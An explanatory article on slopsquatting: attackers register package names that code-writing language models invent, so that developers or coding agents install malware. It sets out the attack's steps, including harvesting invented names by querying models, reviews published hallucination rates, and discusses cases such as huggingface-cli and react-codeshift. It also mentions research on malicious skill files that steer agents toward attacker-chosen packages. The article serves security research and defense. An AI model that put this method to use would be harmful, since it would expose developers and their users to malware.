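# Package hallucination and slopsquatting: software packages that language models invent and attackers can register

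## How can an invented package name become an attack?

Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, an error called package hallucination. A package is a bundle of reusable code that a developer installs from a public registry with one command. If nobody has registered the invented name, the installation fails and the developer loses a few minutes. But anyone can register an unused name, and whoever does so controls what the next person who follows the model's recommendation installs. Registering an invented name to catch those people is called slopsquatting. The term dates from April 2025, nearly two years after a security researcher first demonstrated the attack.

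### Packages and registries

Programs are rarely written from scratch. To read an image file or query a database, a developer installs a package that somebody else wrote and shared on a registry. The two largest registries are PyPI, for Python, and npm, for JavaScript. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, counts about 857,000 names on PyPI and 4.2 million on npm. The developer types `pip install` or `npm install` followed by a name, and the package manager, a program on the developer's machine, downloads whatever the registry holds under that name, along with any other packages it depends on. (The JavaScript package manager is also named npm.) Each name belongs to only one package, so the name determines which package is downloaded. The developer usually doesn't specify an author and often doesn't know who the author is.

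Anyone with an email address can open an account and upload a package for free, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. This openness is much of the reason the registries grew so large, and attackers have long exploited it. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 245,000 malicious packages found in open-source registries in 2023. In May of that year, PyPI suspended new accounts and uploads because of a surge in malicious activity.

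Registry rules limit which invented names an attacker can register. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names and treats spellings that differ only in capitals or in hyphens and underscores as the same name. On npm, an organization can own a prefix, and outsiders cannot register anything under it. In April 2026 Churilov sent PyPI's security team and Socket, a security company, a list of names that five recent models had all invented. Socket judged six of the 18 npm names unusable for an attacker: four were under an organization's prefix, one already belonged to a published package, and npm itself held one. PyPI's team replied that its rules left 41 of more than a hundred names open.

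### Why installing a package can run its author's code

Installing a package can run code, though sometimes it only copies files. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Malicious Third-Party Dependencies*, Ladisa, Sahin and colleagues (2023) examined the package managers of seven programming languages. They found three ways for a package to run code during installation and four more for it to do so later, when someone builds, tests or runs a program that uses it.

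Python packages come in two forms. A source distribution contains a script, `setup.py`, which pip executes during installation, and the package's author can write anything in it. A prebuilt package has no such script and runs no code during installation. Pip installs the prebuilt form when both exist, but an attacker can upload only a source distribution. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3721* (2026), a security advisory for pip, describes installing a source distribution from an untrusted index as "already an unsafe operation that executes code during install time".

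Until version 12 of npm came out in July 2026, `npm install` ran any installation script that came with a package or with its direct and indirect dependencies. Nesbitt (2026) complained in *npm's defaults are bad* that very few packages need these scripts, and most that do compile code for the user's machine. The rival package managers pnpm and Bun already blocked them. Version 12 blocks them too unless the developer allows them, according to *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) by GitHub, which runs npm. The developer can list the packages whose scripts are waiting and approve or deny each one, as GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains.

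The new npm default only delays an attack from a malicious package, because the package's code also runs when the developer's program imports it, and developers normally install packages in order to import them. The delay may give somebody a chance to look at what they have just downloaded.

### What counts as an invented name

Spracklen and colleagues define package hallucination as generated code that recommends or refers to a package that does not exist. Whether a package exists depends on the registry. If a name is registered on npm but not on PyPI, a model that recommends it to a Python programmer makes the same kind of mistake as one that invents a name. A model does not look names up unless it is connected to a search tool. It predicts a likely continuation of the text, and because package names follow conventions, a likely name often looks reasonable.

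A Python package can be installed under one name and imported under another. For example, developers install the image library Pillow with `pip install Pillow` but import it with `import PIL`. Pillow began as an offshoot of an older library called PIL and kept the import name so that existing programs would keep working. PyPI does not require the two names to match, so the Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* warns against blindly installing a package whose name matches an import line, since it may be the wrong package or even a malicious one.

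A model that writes `import PIL` is right, but it is guessing when it turns an import name into an install command. For a less well-known package, the guess can be a name that nobody has registered. Churilov therefore doesn't count a name as a hallucination if it appears only in import statements and maps to a known real package. If a model offers the name even once as something to install, it remains a suspected hallucination, because the install command will fetch whatever is registered under exactly that name.

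### The attack, step by step

The attacker starts by asking a popular model many of the programming questions that developers ask, which are easy to find on question-and-answer sites. A script collects the package names from the model's answers, looks each one up in the registry, and lists those with no entry. Churilov, who ran this first stage for research on about 200,000 answers from five models, estimates that a sweep of that size costs only about $1,160.

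Next, the attacker registers a package under one of the names on the list. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) point out in *Package Hallucinations* that an attacker can write a convincing description, host fake documentation and set up a code page that imitates a legitimate project, so even a developer who does some checking may be reassured.

Models tend to repeat the names they invent, so once an attacker has registered one, a developer who puts a similar question to the same model or a related one may get the same name. Before the registration, the install command would have failed and exposed the model's mistake. Now it succeeds, and what looks like an ordinary installation puts the attacker's code on the developer's machine. If other people install the developer's own project, the malware may spread to them too. The suggestion may also be followed by a coding agent, a model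 that runs install commands itself with little or no human review, in which case possibly no person ever reads the name.

Checking the model's suggestions against a list of existing packages is the most obvious precaution, but it catches an invented name only until someone registers it.

The attacker needs only a registry account and access to the models that the victims use, and never has to contact the victims. Spracklen and colleagues explicitly exclude from their threat model tampering with those models, by retraining or otherwise. Churilov adopts that threat model and adds that the attacker has neither broken into the company that provides the model nor gained privileged access to anybody's computer.

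The threat model makes a much stronger assumption about victims. Spracklen and colleagues posit users who "fully trust" the model to name only valid packages and who install them without sufficient checking. There may be many such users, but the threat model does not measure how many, and every developer who checks where a package came from reduces the attacker's gains. The attacker also has little control over who installs the malicious package, since it reaches whoever happens to ask a question that leads the model to invent its name. This makes the attack better suited to stealing passwords from anyone than to spying on a particular company.

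### The arangodb demonstration of 2023

Early assessments of code-writing models, in 2021, rated the risk that they would suggest malicious packages as low, but according to Spracklen and colleagues, they did not explicitly consider packages that the model had made up. Bar Lanyado, then a researcher at the security company Vulcan Cyber, published the first public demonstration on June 6, 2023. *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* (Lanyado, 2023) describes how the team asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, popular how-to questions from the programming site Stack Overflow on more than 40 subjects. After each answer, they asked for more packages that would do the same job. For more than 40 of the 201 questions about Node.js, the system that runs JavaScript outside a browser, ChatGPT recommended at least one package that did not exist on npm. It also recommended at least one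 nonexistent package for more than 80 of the 227 Python questions.

Lanyado used one of the missing packages as a worked example. Playing the attacker, Lanyado asked ChatGPT how to use ArangoDB, a real database, from Node.js and requested the answer as an install command. In reply to a second question, ChatGPT recommended a package called `arangodb`. This was a natural guess because it is the product's name, but npm had no such package. ArangoDB publishes its official JavaScript client as `arangojs`.

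Lanyado then published a harmless package called `arangodb` on npm. When installed, it sent the computer's name, the package's name and the path of its folder to the researchers' server, which was enough to show that outside code had run. Posing as an unsuspecting user, Lanyado asked ChatGPT a similar question, and it recommended `arangodb` again. Lanyado installed the package, and the data arrived at the server.

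Lanyado notes that ChatGPT's training data stopped in September 2021, so it had not learned about the new package. Most likely, it made the same mistake twice, and registering the package turned that mistake into a working instruction. The demonstration convincingly shows that the steps of the attack work together.

The demonstration is much weaker evidence of danger to ordinary developers. The researchers acted as both attacker and victim, so the "victim" was always going to install the package. The name also came up only on the second question, and asking a model for more packages after it has given its best answer probably makes it more likely to suggest names it has less basis for. Lanyado later investigated whether strangers would install an invented package, using a different name, `huggingface-cli`. The test package reported back through a script that npm ran automatically before installation,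 but npm 12 would by default wait for the developer's approval before running it.

### Typosquatting and dependency confusion

Attacks that get people to install the wrong package are more than a decade older than code-writing models. In typosquatting, the attacker registers a name one or two characters away from that of a popular package and waits for a developer to make that typo. In slopsquatting, the developer may copy the name correctly, because the error is in the model's answer. Defenders can list likely misspellings of a popular name in advance, but an invented name need not resemble any real one. Lanyado stressed this difference in 2023, arguing that the familiar techniques were already detectable and that a package published under a name ChatGPT had invented would escape notice.

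In practice, the two attacks overlap more than that argument implies. Of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented, 54 differ by a single edit from the name of a registered package. A registry that checks for typosquatting might therefore catch many of them, whether a person or a model made the error.

Dependency confusion starts from a name that is real but private. Suppose a company keeps an internal package, at version 1.2.0, on its own registry, and an attacker uploads a public package with the same name, numbered 99.0.0. Depending on its configuration, the company's package manager may choose the higher version and install the attacker's code, even though everyone typed the correct name. The researcher Alex Birsan published the method in February 2021, after using it to get into more than 35 large companies, including Apple and Microsoft, and collecting over $130,000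 in rewards for reporting the flaw. As Nesbitt explains, the hard part was finding the internal names, which Birsan had to extract from leaked files and error messages, one company at a time. A slopsquatter can get names simply by querying a model.

Nesbitt also suggests that the two could merge. Models train on public code, some of which mentions private packages by accident, so a name that looks invented may belong to a company's private package. An attacker who registered that name could reach the company's developers without having targeted them. Nesbitt calls the idea speculative and knows of no case.

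### Where the word comes from

Lanyado called the technique "AI package hallucination", a term that covered both the model's mistake and the attack that exploits it. In April 2025, Andrew Nesbitt, who created the package index Ecosyste.ms, told Seth Larson, developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, that the attack needed a good name. Larson suggested a better one, "slopsquatting", from "slop", the slang for careless AI output, and "typosquatting". Nesbitt posted it on the social network Mastodon with credit to Larson, calling it "the AI brother of typosquatting" in the text that Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, reproduces. By April 8, Gooding (2025) was explaining the term on Socket's security blog in *The Rise of Slopsquatting*.

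The two had been discussing registries' logs of failed requests. Each entry records a package that somebody tried to install and could not find, so a registry could use the logs to see which invented names people ask for and which of them an attacker would most want to own. Nesbitt has since heard people describe those logs as "toxic waste".

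## How often do models invent packages, and can the names be predicted?

Published rates run from about 2% to more than 60%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted. The mention-level rate is the share of package names in a model's output that are invented, while the generation-level rate is the share of responses that contain at least one invented name. A response with ten real packages and one invented one counts as one failure in eleven names under the first measure and one failure in one response under the second. The leading models of early 2026 fail a few percent of the time on either measure. Many of the invented names recur when a model is asked again, and all five models in a large 2026 test invented the same small group of names.

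### Lanyado's counts of 2023 and 2024

Looking back in March 2024 on the first ChatGPT test, Lanyado, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, gave its size as 457 questions and said that almost 30% of them had produced an invented package. (The Python and Node.js questions in the original post add up to 428, which gives a similar share.)

The 2024 test was about a hundred times larger. Lanyado asked four models 47,803 how-to questions covering five programming languages. GPT-3.5 invented packages for 22.2% of the questions, GPT-4 for 24.2%, Cohere's Coral for 29.1% and Google's Gemini Pro for 64.5%. The prompt included an instruction to admit not knowing an answer, which Lanyado had expected to make invented packages rarer.

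These percentages count conversations with at least one invented package. According to Dark Reading's *Pervasive LLM Hallucinations Expand Code Developer Attack Surface*, Lanyado asked each model for one package and then for ten more that would solve the same problem, so a model had eleven chances to invent one. If each package had an independent 2.5% chance of being invented, 24% of conversations would contain an invented name, which is roughly GPT-4's result. Gemini's 64.5% would require a chance of about 9% per package. The true per-package rates would be somewhat higher if inventions are not independent, and they probably aren't, because a model that has run out of real packages probably invents several in a row.

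Spracklen and colleagues later compared Lanyado's figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with their own and found Lanyado's four to six times higher, though they swapped his two figures. Their own rates were 5.76% of package mentions for GPT-3.5 and 4.05% for GPT-4. The difference in units could account for the whole gap. On the same simple assumption, a 4.05% rate per package would produce an invented name in 37% of eleven-package conversations, which is more than Lanyado saw.

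Lanyado's totals also include names that no attacker could use. GPT-4's hallucination rate was 25% for Python, 19.3% for Node.js, 30.9% for Go and 28.7% for .NET. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that an attacker could have exploited only 2.9% of the Go cases and 21.2% of the .NET cases. Go has no central registry, and many of its invented packages pointed to web domains or user accounts that somebody already owned. The .NET registry reserves prefixes such as Microsoft's, so an attacker can't register names that begin with them.

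### Sixteen models and 2.23 million package names

Spracklen and colleagues tested three commercial models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo) and 13 open models (including versions of CodeLlama, DeepSeek Coder and Mistral), whose weights anyone can download. They tested all 16 in Python and 14 of them in JavaScript as well. Each of these 30 tests used 19,200 prompts, for a total of 576,000 code samples.

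Half of the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions, drawn from 240 topic tags. For the other half, the researchers had another model, Llama-2 70B, turn the registry description of each of the most downloaded packages into a request for code that does the same job. Both halves had an older part and a part from 2023. The models' hallucination rate was about 10% higher on average for the recent topics.

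Import statements do not reliably show which packages a piece of code needs, so the researchers collected names in three ways. They searched the answers for `pip install` and `npm install` commands, which appeared in only 7% of the output. They gave each code sample back to the model that wrote it and asked which packages the code required, as a developer might after an error message. They also gave the model the original question again and asked which packages would help. A name counted as invented if it was missing from lists of everything on PyPI and npm as of January 10, 2024. Invented names that somebody had already registered by then were counted as real, so the researchers treat their rates as a lower bound.

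The models produced 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. Of these invented names, 205,474 were distinct. The commercial models averaged 5.2% and the open models 21.7%. All 14 models tested in both languages invented names more often in JavaScript than in Python. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59% in Python, 4.00% in JavaScript and 3.76% across both. The paper gives 3.59% as the model's overall rate, but the detailed results show that this is the rate for Python alone.

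The models that invented packages least often used a smaller range of well-known packages. They also scored highest on EvalPlus, a test of whether generated code is correct, so there was no sign of a trade-off between inventing fewer names and coding well.

The 19.7% is a share of package names, but news reports often present it as a share of code samples. Even the University of Texas at San Antonio, where Spracklen was a doctoral student, announced that 440,445 of "2.23 million code samples" referred to invented packages (UTSA, 2025). The 2.23 million were package names, from 576,000 samples that averaged almost four names each. The paper does not report the share of samples that contained an invented name.

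### Do the same names come back?

An attacker needs a name that models will invent again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. 43% of the names appeared in all ten reruns, and 39% appeared in none.

Lanyado's repetition rates are much lower. Over 100 repeats of 20 questions, the same invented package came back between 13.6% (GPT-3.5) and 24.2% (Coral) of the time. Different temperature settings may explain some of the difference. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each word is, and most models run at 0.7 to 1 by default. In their main experiment, Spracklen and colleagues asked for package lists at 0.01, which removes almost all randomness. If the reruns used the same setting, repetition was more likely in them than in an ordinary chat.

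Raising the temperature makes models invent more packages. The OpenAI models' rate rose only slightly between 0 and 1 and then steeply, reaching 8.9% for GPT-4 and 31.8% for GPT-3.5 at the maximum of 2. The open models accept temperatures up to 5, and at the top of that range they produced more invented packages than real ones.

When the researchers tried three settings that discard improbable words, the rate of invented names rose slightly, by 1.16% on average. In many cases, then, the invented name is probably the model's likeliest answer rather than an unlucky draw. That would explain why the same name keeps returning, and it would make the problem hard to fix by adjusting a setting.

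Still, the models could often detect invented packages when asked directly. When asked whether a name from their own output was a valid Python package, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek answered correctly more than 75% of the time. CodeLlama called most packages valid, whether or not they were.

### What the invented names look like

Few invented names are near misses of real ones. Spracklen and colleagues counted the single-character changes needed to turn each of 76,489 invented Python names into the closest real one. One or two changes were enough for 13.4% of the names, while 37.9% needed three to five and 48.6% needed six or more.

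Spracklen and colleagues measured only how far each invented name is from a single real name, and they have no category for blends of two names. They suggest that names in the middle group, three to five changes apart, may share a root word. *幽靈依賴* ("Ghost Dependencies"), a Taiwanese news article by 張 (2026), wrongly describes this group, reporting that 38% of invented names splice two real package names together. Blends do occur, but the 38% figure doesn't measure how often.

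Some invented names belong to real packages in another language. Of the invented Python names, 8.7% exist on npm, the JavaScript registry, and 0.8% exist on eight other registries combined. Only 133 names (0.17%) belonged to packages that had disappeared from PyPI, though the researchers had expected many such leftovers from training data.

Of the distinct invented names, 81% each appeared in the output of only one of the 16 models, even though the models included several versions of GPT, CodeLlama and DeepSeek. This suggests that an attacker would have to study each model separately.

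### The 2026 replication

Churilov put the same prompts to five newer models, released between October 2025 and March 2026, and collected one answer per prompt. The rates most people quote from this work, 4.62% to 6.10%, are out of date because Churilov withdrew them in November 2026 with the paper's fourth version. They appeared in 張's article and in the abstract of a talk at an October conference of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026).

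The earlier versions had checked names against old package lists and counted the import names of real packages as inventions. For the fourth version, Churilov looked up each remaining candidate on the live registries, using two methods and two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He then compared the date of any package found with the date of the model's answer. Every model's rate fell by about a fifth. In the table, the first three columns of figures are percentages of package mentions, and the last two are percentages of responses.

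| Model | Invented, overall | Invented, Python | Invented, JavaScript | Responses with an invented name | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 2.34 | 1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 2.75 | 18.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 3.39 | 8.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 2.66 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 2.15 | 31.51 |

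GPT-5.4-mini has the highest mention-level rate of the five models but the lowest generation-level rate. Of the roughly 19,600 packages it named, 982 were invented, a mention-level rate of 5.02%. Its generation-level rate is 2.15%, but for 31.51% of the prompts (about 12,600 of 39,969) it declined to answer or returned no usable code. These responses name no packages, so they don't affect the mention-level rate, but they lower the generation-level rate because they count as responses without an invented name. Excluding them would raise that rate to about 3.1% and put the model in the middle of the ranking. The 5.02% is more useful to a developer deciding whether to trust a package name.

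Churilov concludes that the 2026 models invent packages about as often as the best commercial models did in 2024. The gap between open and closed models has disappeared, at least at this level, because the rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the one open model, is within the range of the others. All five newer models do worse in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of 2024. GPT-4 Turbo invented 3.59% of its Python names and 4.00% of its JavaScript names, while Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the newer group, invented 4.38% and 2.04%.

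Churilov tentatively suggests that the Python rate is higher because Python names follow a wider mix of conventions than npm names, which leaves more ways to build a plausible wrong one. The difference may also be partly a measurement error. Churilov used a table of about 1,157 common cases to separate Python import names from package names, and rarer mismatches still count as inventions. Only Python needed this correction, so any remaining errors raise only the Python rate.

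The 2024 and 2026 studies shared prompts but collected package names differently, which also makes their results less comparable. Churilov took names from the install commands and import statements in a single answer, whereas most of the 2024 names came from asking the model to list packages. GPT-4 Turbo named about four packages per Python prompt in 2024, and Claude Haiku 4.5 named fewer than one per prompt in 2026. Nearly every 2024 model did worse on the Stack Overflow questions than on the model-written prompts, while all five newer models did better on the Stack Overflow questions. The newer models may have trained on those questions, or the change in method may be responsible. The safest conclusion is that frontier models still invent a few percent of the packages they name, but these results are weak evidence on whether models have improved since GPT-4 Turbo.

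### Names that all five models invent

The five models Churilov tested invented 2,282 distinct names, and all five invented 104 of them. Those 104 are less than 5% of the names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. An attacker can register these common names to reach users of several companies' models at once, even though most invented names are rare and hard to predict, and 81% of those found in 2024 were unique to one model.

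Older accounts give 127 shared names, 53 of them open to registration. The 127 included 26 names that had appeared only in correct import statements, and the 53 is out of date because the list has changed. Twelve of the 16 shared npm names remain candidates for an attacker to register. There is no new count for the 88 shared names on PyPI, whose security team had not said which of the earlier names its rules left open to registration.

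Churilov suggests two reasons why models from different companies invent the same package name. One is that they share training data. If tutorials and forum posts refer to a package by its import name or a nickname, every model trained on them learns the wrong name. The other is that models apply naming rules too broadly. Programs that use Ember, a JavaScript framework, import parts of it under names like `@ember/service`. These names look like npm packages published under an organization's prefix, so models tell users to install them, although Ember ships them only inside its main package. This example is harmless because Ember owns the prefix. If either explanation is right, one company cannot eliminate the shared names by retraining its own model, because other companies' models would still recommend them.

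Both explanations fit the evidence, but nobody has tested them. Churilov found that of the 1,005 names invented by DeepSeek V3.2 or GPT-5.4-mini, 344 were invented by both, a far larger overlap than for any other pair, but could not tell whether the cause was shared data or similar tendencies. There is also no explanation for why Claude Haiku 4.5 invented fewer names than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, when smaller models in a family usually invent more. Spracklen and colleagues also left the underlying cause open.

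### Other languages, harder prompts and agents

Hallucination rates seem to vary less between models in Rust, a language used for software such as browsers and operating systems. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (crates are Rust's packages), Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) gave 2,794 coding tasks to models from six families, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found similar rates across families, and neither model size nor settings made much difference. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) also found that size mattered less in Rust than in Python for two small open DeepSeek models. Going from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters cut the mention-level rate from 35.6% to 12.6% in Python, but only from 49.1% to 44.8% in Rust.

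High rates in Rust do not directly measure the danger. Zheng and colleagues counted only crates mentioned in source code, and a mention downloads nothing until the developer also lists the crate in a separate file, `Cargo.toml`. The researchers treat an invented crate as an early warning that a developer may look for a crate that doesn't exist.

The prompt matters at least as much as the language. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and found hallucination rates of 0 to 10% on routine tasks and 40 to 73% on prompts written to bait the model into inventing a package. Developers presumably send far more routine prompts than baiting ones. An attacker can send as many baiting prompts as they like to collect invented names, but those names are useful only if routine prompts also produce them.

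Churilov's rates are for models as of late April 2026, and the companies have since released newer ones. The prompts had been public since January 2025, so the models may have trained on them, which would make the measured rates too low. The study also left out coding agents, which can look up a name before installing it. *Slopsquatting*, research by the security vendor TrendAI, warns that agents also invent plausible package names, but Churilov's percentages don't measure how often an invented name gets past an agent's checks.

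## Do people and agents install invented packages, and have attackers exploited this?

People have installed packages under names that language models invented, and coding agents probably have too. In the two best-documented cases, security researchers had registered the names first and left the packages empty, so nobody was harmed. Security companies have linked several malware campaigns to slopsquatting. Their reports describe malicious packages with plausible names, but none shows that the attackers got those names from a model.

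### The huggingface-cli experiment

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, offers a command-line tool called `huggingface-cli`. It came as part of a larger package, so the correct install command was `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`, but models kept recommending `pip install huggingface-cli`, according to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024). A person could easily make the same mistake, because users type `huggingface-cli` to run the tool.

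In December 2023 Lanyado, who had moved to Lasso Security, uploaded an empty package named `huggingface-cli` to PyPI. Automated programs download most new packages, for example to scan them for malware, so Lanyado also uploaded a dummy package with a meaningless name to estimate how much of the traffic came from scanners. After three months, Lanyado reported more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads of `huggingface-cli`. The Register put the number at more than 15,000, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

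By February 2024, the installation instructions for GraphTranslator, an Alibaba research project, included Lanyado's package. Lanyado searched GitHub and found that several large companies, including Hugging Face itself, used or recommended the package in their projects. The mistake was easy to miss because many machine-learning libraries install `huggingface_hub`, which provides the real `huggingface-cli` tool. A user could run the useless install command, type `huggingface-cli` and find that the tool worked.

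The experiment shows convincingly that strangers will install a package whose name models invented, but it does not show how many people did. Each download is one file request, and a company's build system may reinstall every package whenever someone changes the code, so a single project can account for hundreds of downloads. The dummy package could not correct for these repeat downloads because, although it attracted the scanners that visit every new package, no project listed it as a requirement.

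Download counts also don't show why people installed the package. Some may have followed a model's advice, some may have followed Alibaba's instructions, and some may have guessed the package name from the name of the tool. The Register describes Alibaba as fooled by AI, but whoever wrote the instructions could also have guessed the name. Official documentation sometimes contains the same kind of error. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen reports that the instructions for MikroORM, a database library, named a package nobody had published.

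### How react-codeshift spread

Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, then searched npm and GitHub for more commands that named missing packages. One name, `react-codeshift`, appeared in more than 200 GitHub repositories (a repository holds a project's files and their history). In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen (2026) explains the name as a blend of `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, two real tools that rewrite code automatically. Eriksen registered it as an empty package on January 14, 2026.

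Eriksen traced every copy to one set of changes to a repository on October 17, 2025. The changes added 47 skills, files of instructions that a coding agent loads for a particular kind of task. A model had written them, apparently without human review, and at least two included an instruction to run `react-codeshift`. Other users then copied the repository. About 100 of the copies kept the file in its original place, one user put it into more than 30 of their own repositories, and somebody translated it into Japanese. By January the name was in 237 repositories, none of them a major project.

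The 237 repositories therefore contain copies of one mistake. In the `arangodb` demonstration, the attack worked only because ChatGPT invented the same name twice. A skill file that contains an invented name removes that requirement, because any agent that loads the file receives the same instruction, even if its own model would never have invented the name.

The skills used `npx`, a command that downloads an npm package and runs it in one step. It asks for confirmation first, but Eriksen expects agents and most people to agree without checking. Npm 12's block on installation scripts would help little, because `npx` runs the package itself.

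Eriksen's empty package had about 74 downloads on the day of registration, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the following days. Packages that nobody wants usually get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from scanners and services that copy the registry, and none after that. Eriksen concludes that the later downloads came from agents following the skills. This is plausible, but npm's counts don't show who downloaded the package, and a person trying out the skill would add to them in the same way. Even if Eriksen is right, agents downloaded the package only 12 times in those five days.

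Nobody planted `react-codeshift` deliberately, but Vaughan (2026) describes May 2026 research on malicious skill files that make a coding agent more likely to recommend packages the attacker chooses, including invented ones.

### How often does anyone register an invented name?

Lanyado and Eriksen each registered an invented name to see what would happen. To find out how often other people register such names, Churilov checked the registries in November 2026 for the 2,282 names that five models had invented in April. Somebody had registered 25 of them, or about 1%, in roughly six months.

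At least one of the 25 contained malware, which npm had since removed. Two others were harmless placeholders. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the remaining 22 and draws no conclusion about why people registered them, since researchers and companies also reserve names to keep attackers out. Churilov also did not compare the invented names with similar names that no model had invented. Developers constantly publish new packages with plausible names, so some of these registrations may be coincidences.

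The malicious package is the closest documented match to slopsquatting, because a model invented the name before somebody used it for malware. It is still unknown whether the attacker got the name from a model, or whether anyone installed the package on a model's advice.

Churilov could also test whether publishing invented names attracts attackers, because the list of names that all five models invent was accidentally public from April 30 to November 7, 2026. During that time, one of the 104 listed names (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 others (1.1%) were registered. The main comparison, fixed in advance, was with names that exactly four of the models had invented. Among names matched for length and frequency, none of the 87 published ones and two of the 101 unpublished ones were registered.

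This is only weak evidence that publishing such a list is safe. The study could reliably detect an effect only if publication had raised the share of registered names from 1% to about 10.5%. Few people seem to have seen the list, since one archived copy had 20 downloads.

In Churilov's tests, models suggested at least 23 names, 13 on npm and ten on PyPI, that had already belonged to malicious packages the registries later removed. Churilov calls such names natural targets because models keep suggesting them. However, npm has taken over its 13 names, so attackers can't register those again. It's also unclear whether the earlier attackers were slopsquatting. They may have been typosquatters, and the models may make the same errors as people.

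### Have there been real attacks?

Wikipedia's article on slopsquatting stated in July 2026 that no attack had been reported, although several security companies had already claimed otherwise. To support a claim of an attack, an investigator would have to show that models were inventing the package name before the attacker registered it. Evidence that the attacker chose the name because models invented it, or that a victim installed the package on a model's advice, would make the case much stronger.

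#### unused-imports and PhantomRaven

The malicious npm package `unused-imports` is the example security companies cite most readily. The legitimate package is `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, an add-on for ESLint, a program that checks JavaScript code for errors. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas calls the malicious package a potential slopsquatting attack and illustrates it with a hypothetical exchange in which Claude asks permission to install it. Durnas acknowledges that Aikido can't prove what the attackers intended.

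In the original report, Koi Security (2025) found `unused-imports` among 126 malicious npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads in total. Koi named the campaign PhantomRaven and wrote that the attacker had chosen names that models invent, and that victims had installed the packages because an AI recommended them. The report contains no example of a model producing any of the names, and no evidence of why any victim installed one.

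Many of the names have a simpler explanation. ESLint's traditional configuration files let developers leave out the prefix `eslint-plugin-`, so someone who reads `unused-imports` in such a file might try to install it under that name. In *The Return of PhantomRaven*, Misal and Raj (2026) found 88 more packages from the same operator, many of which also drop the first part of a real package's name. They too call the method slopsquatting, but describe one group of names as a bet that developers will forget the prefix. Some of the other names imitate a company's private packages, which is closer to dependency confusion. Models may well make these mistakes too, but attackers would have reason to register the names even if nobody used a model.

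It is also unclear whether PhantomRaven was an attack. In March 2026 its operator contacted Endor Labs, where Misal and Raj work, and denied malicious intent. The operator said the packages collected information to prove to companies that they were vulnerable, possibly in return for a reward. The packages were not labelled as research, and they sent developers' email addresses and system details to the operator's server. Koi had reported that the packages stole passwords and access tokens, but Misal and Raj concluded that they appeared to have taken no credentials.

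Durnas reports that `unused-imports` still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. As with `huggingface-cli`, these downloads could have several causes, and Durnas mentions advice from models, outdated documentation, and other packages that list `unused-imports` as a dependency.

#### The npm campaign of August 2026

In early August 2026 an attacker published more than 700 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours. The original report, OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*, eventually counted 788. Its title calls this slopsquatting, but its text describes the names only as ones that "appear" to be either slopsquatted or randomly generated. The Hacker News (2026) repeated the uncertain version in a quotation from the researcher Paul McCarty. The headline on the French news site Clubic, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent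 les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026), states as fact that the packages exploit AI hallucinations.

Random generation fits the evidence better. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) counted 846 packages and found that the attacker seemed to generate names automatically by combining recurring terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" (buy now, pay later) with other words. One name combines six words, and there is little reason to expect a model to keep inventing such a long, arbitrary combination. The report does not mention hallucination.

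The malware could download a program that gave the attacker remote access to the victim's computer on Windows, macOS and Linux. The packages that OpenSourceMalware described had no installation script and ran their code when a program imported them, so npm 12's new default would not have stopped them.

#### PromptMink

The third campaign involved a coding agent, but the attackers made up the package names themselves. Pezo (2026, *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*) attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. Over seven months, the group published more than 300 versions of 60 packages. Some were bait. These offered working cryptocurrency functions and contained no malware, but they depended on other packages that did. When a registry removed a malicious package, the attackers replaced it and kept the bait.

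On February 28, 2026, one of the bait packages, `@solana-launchpad/sdk`, became a dependency of an automated cryptocurrency trading program. The record of that change lists Claude Opus as co-author. In January, a bot on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, had described using the package for a function it needed. Pezo suggests that coding agents may have been the real targets, since the attackers wrote documentation that made each package look like a perfect fit for its task.

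The packages existed before any model recommended them, so this is not slopsquatting. It is also unclear from the record whether Claude or the human developer chose the package. But the case matters for anyone who relies on an agent to look up package names, because the search would have found a real package with good documentation.

### When an agent installs the package

When a coding agent installs packages without review, an attacker's code may run before anyone sees the package name. The agent also has whatever access the developer gave it, which may include passwords and company servers.

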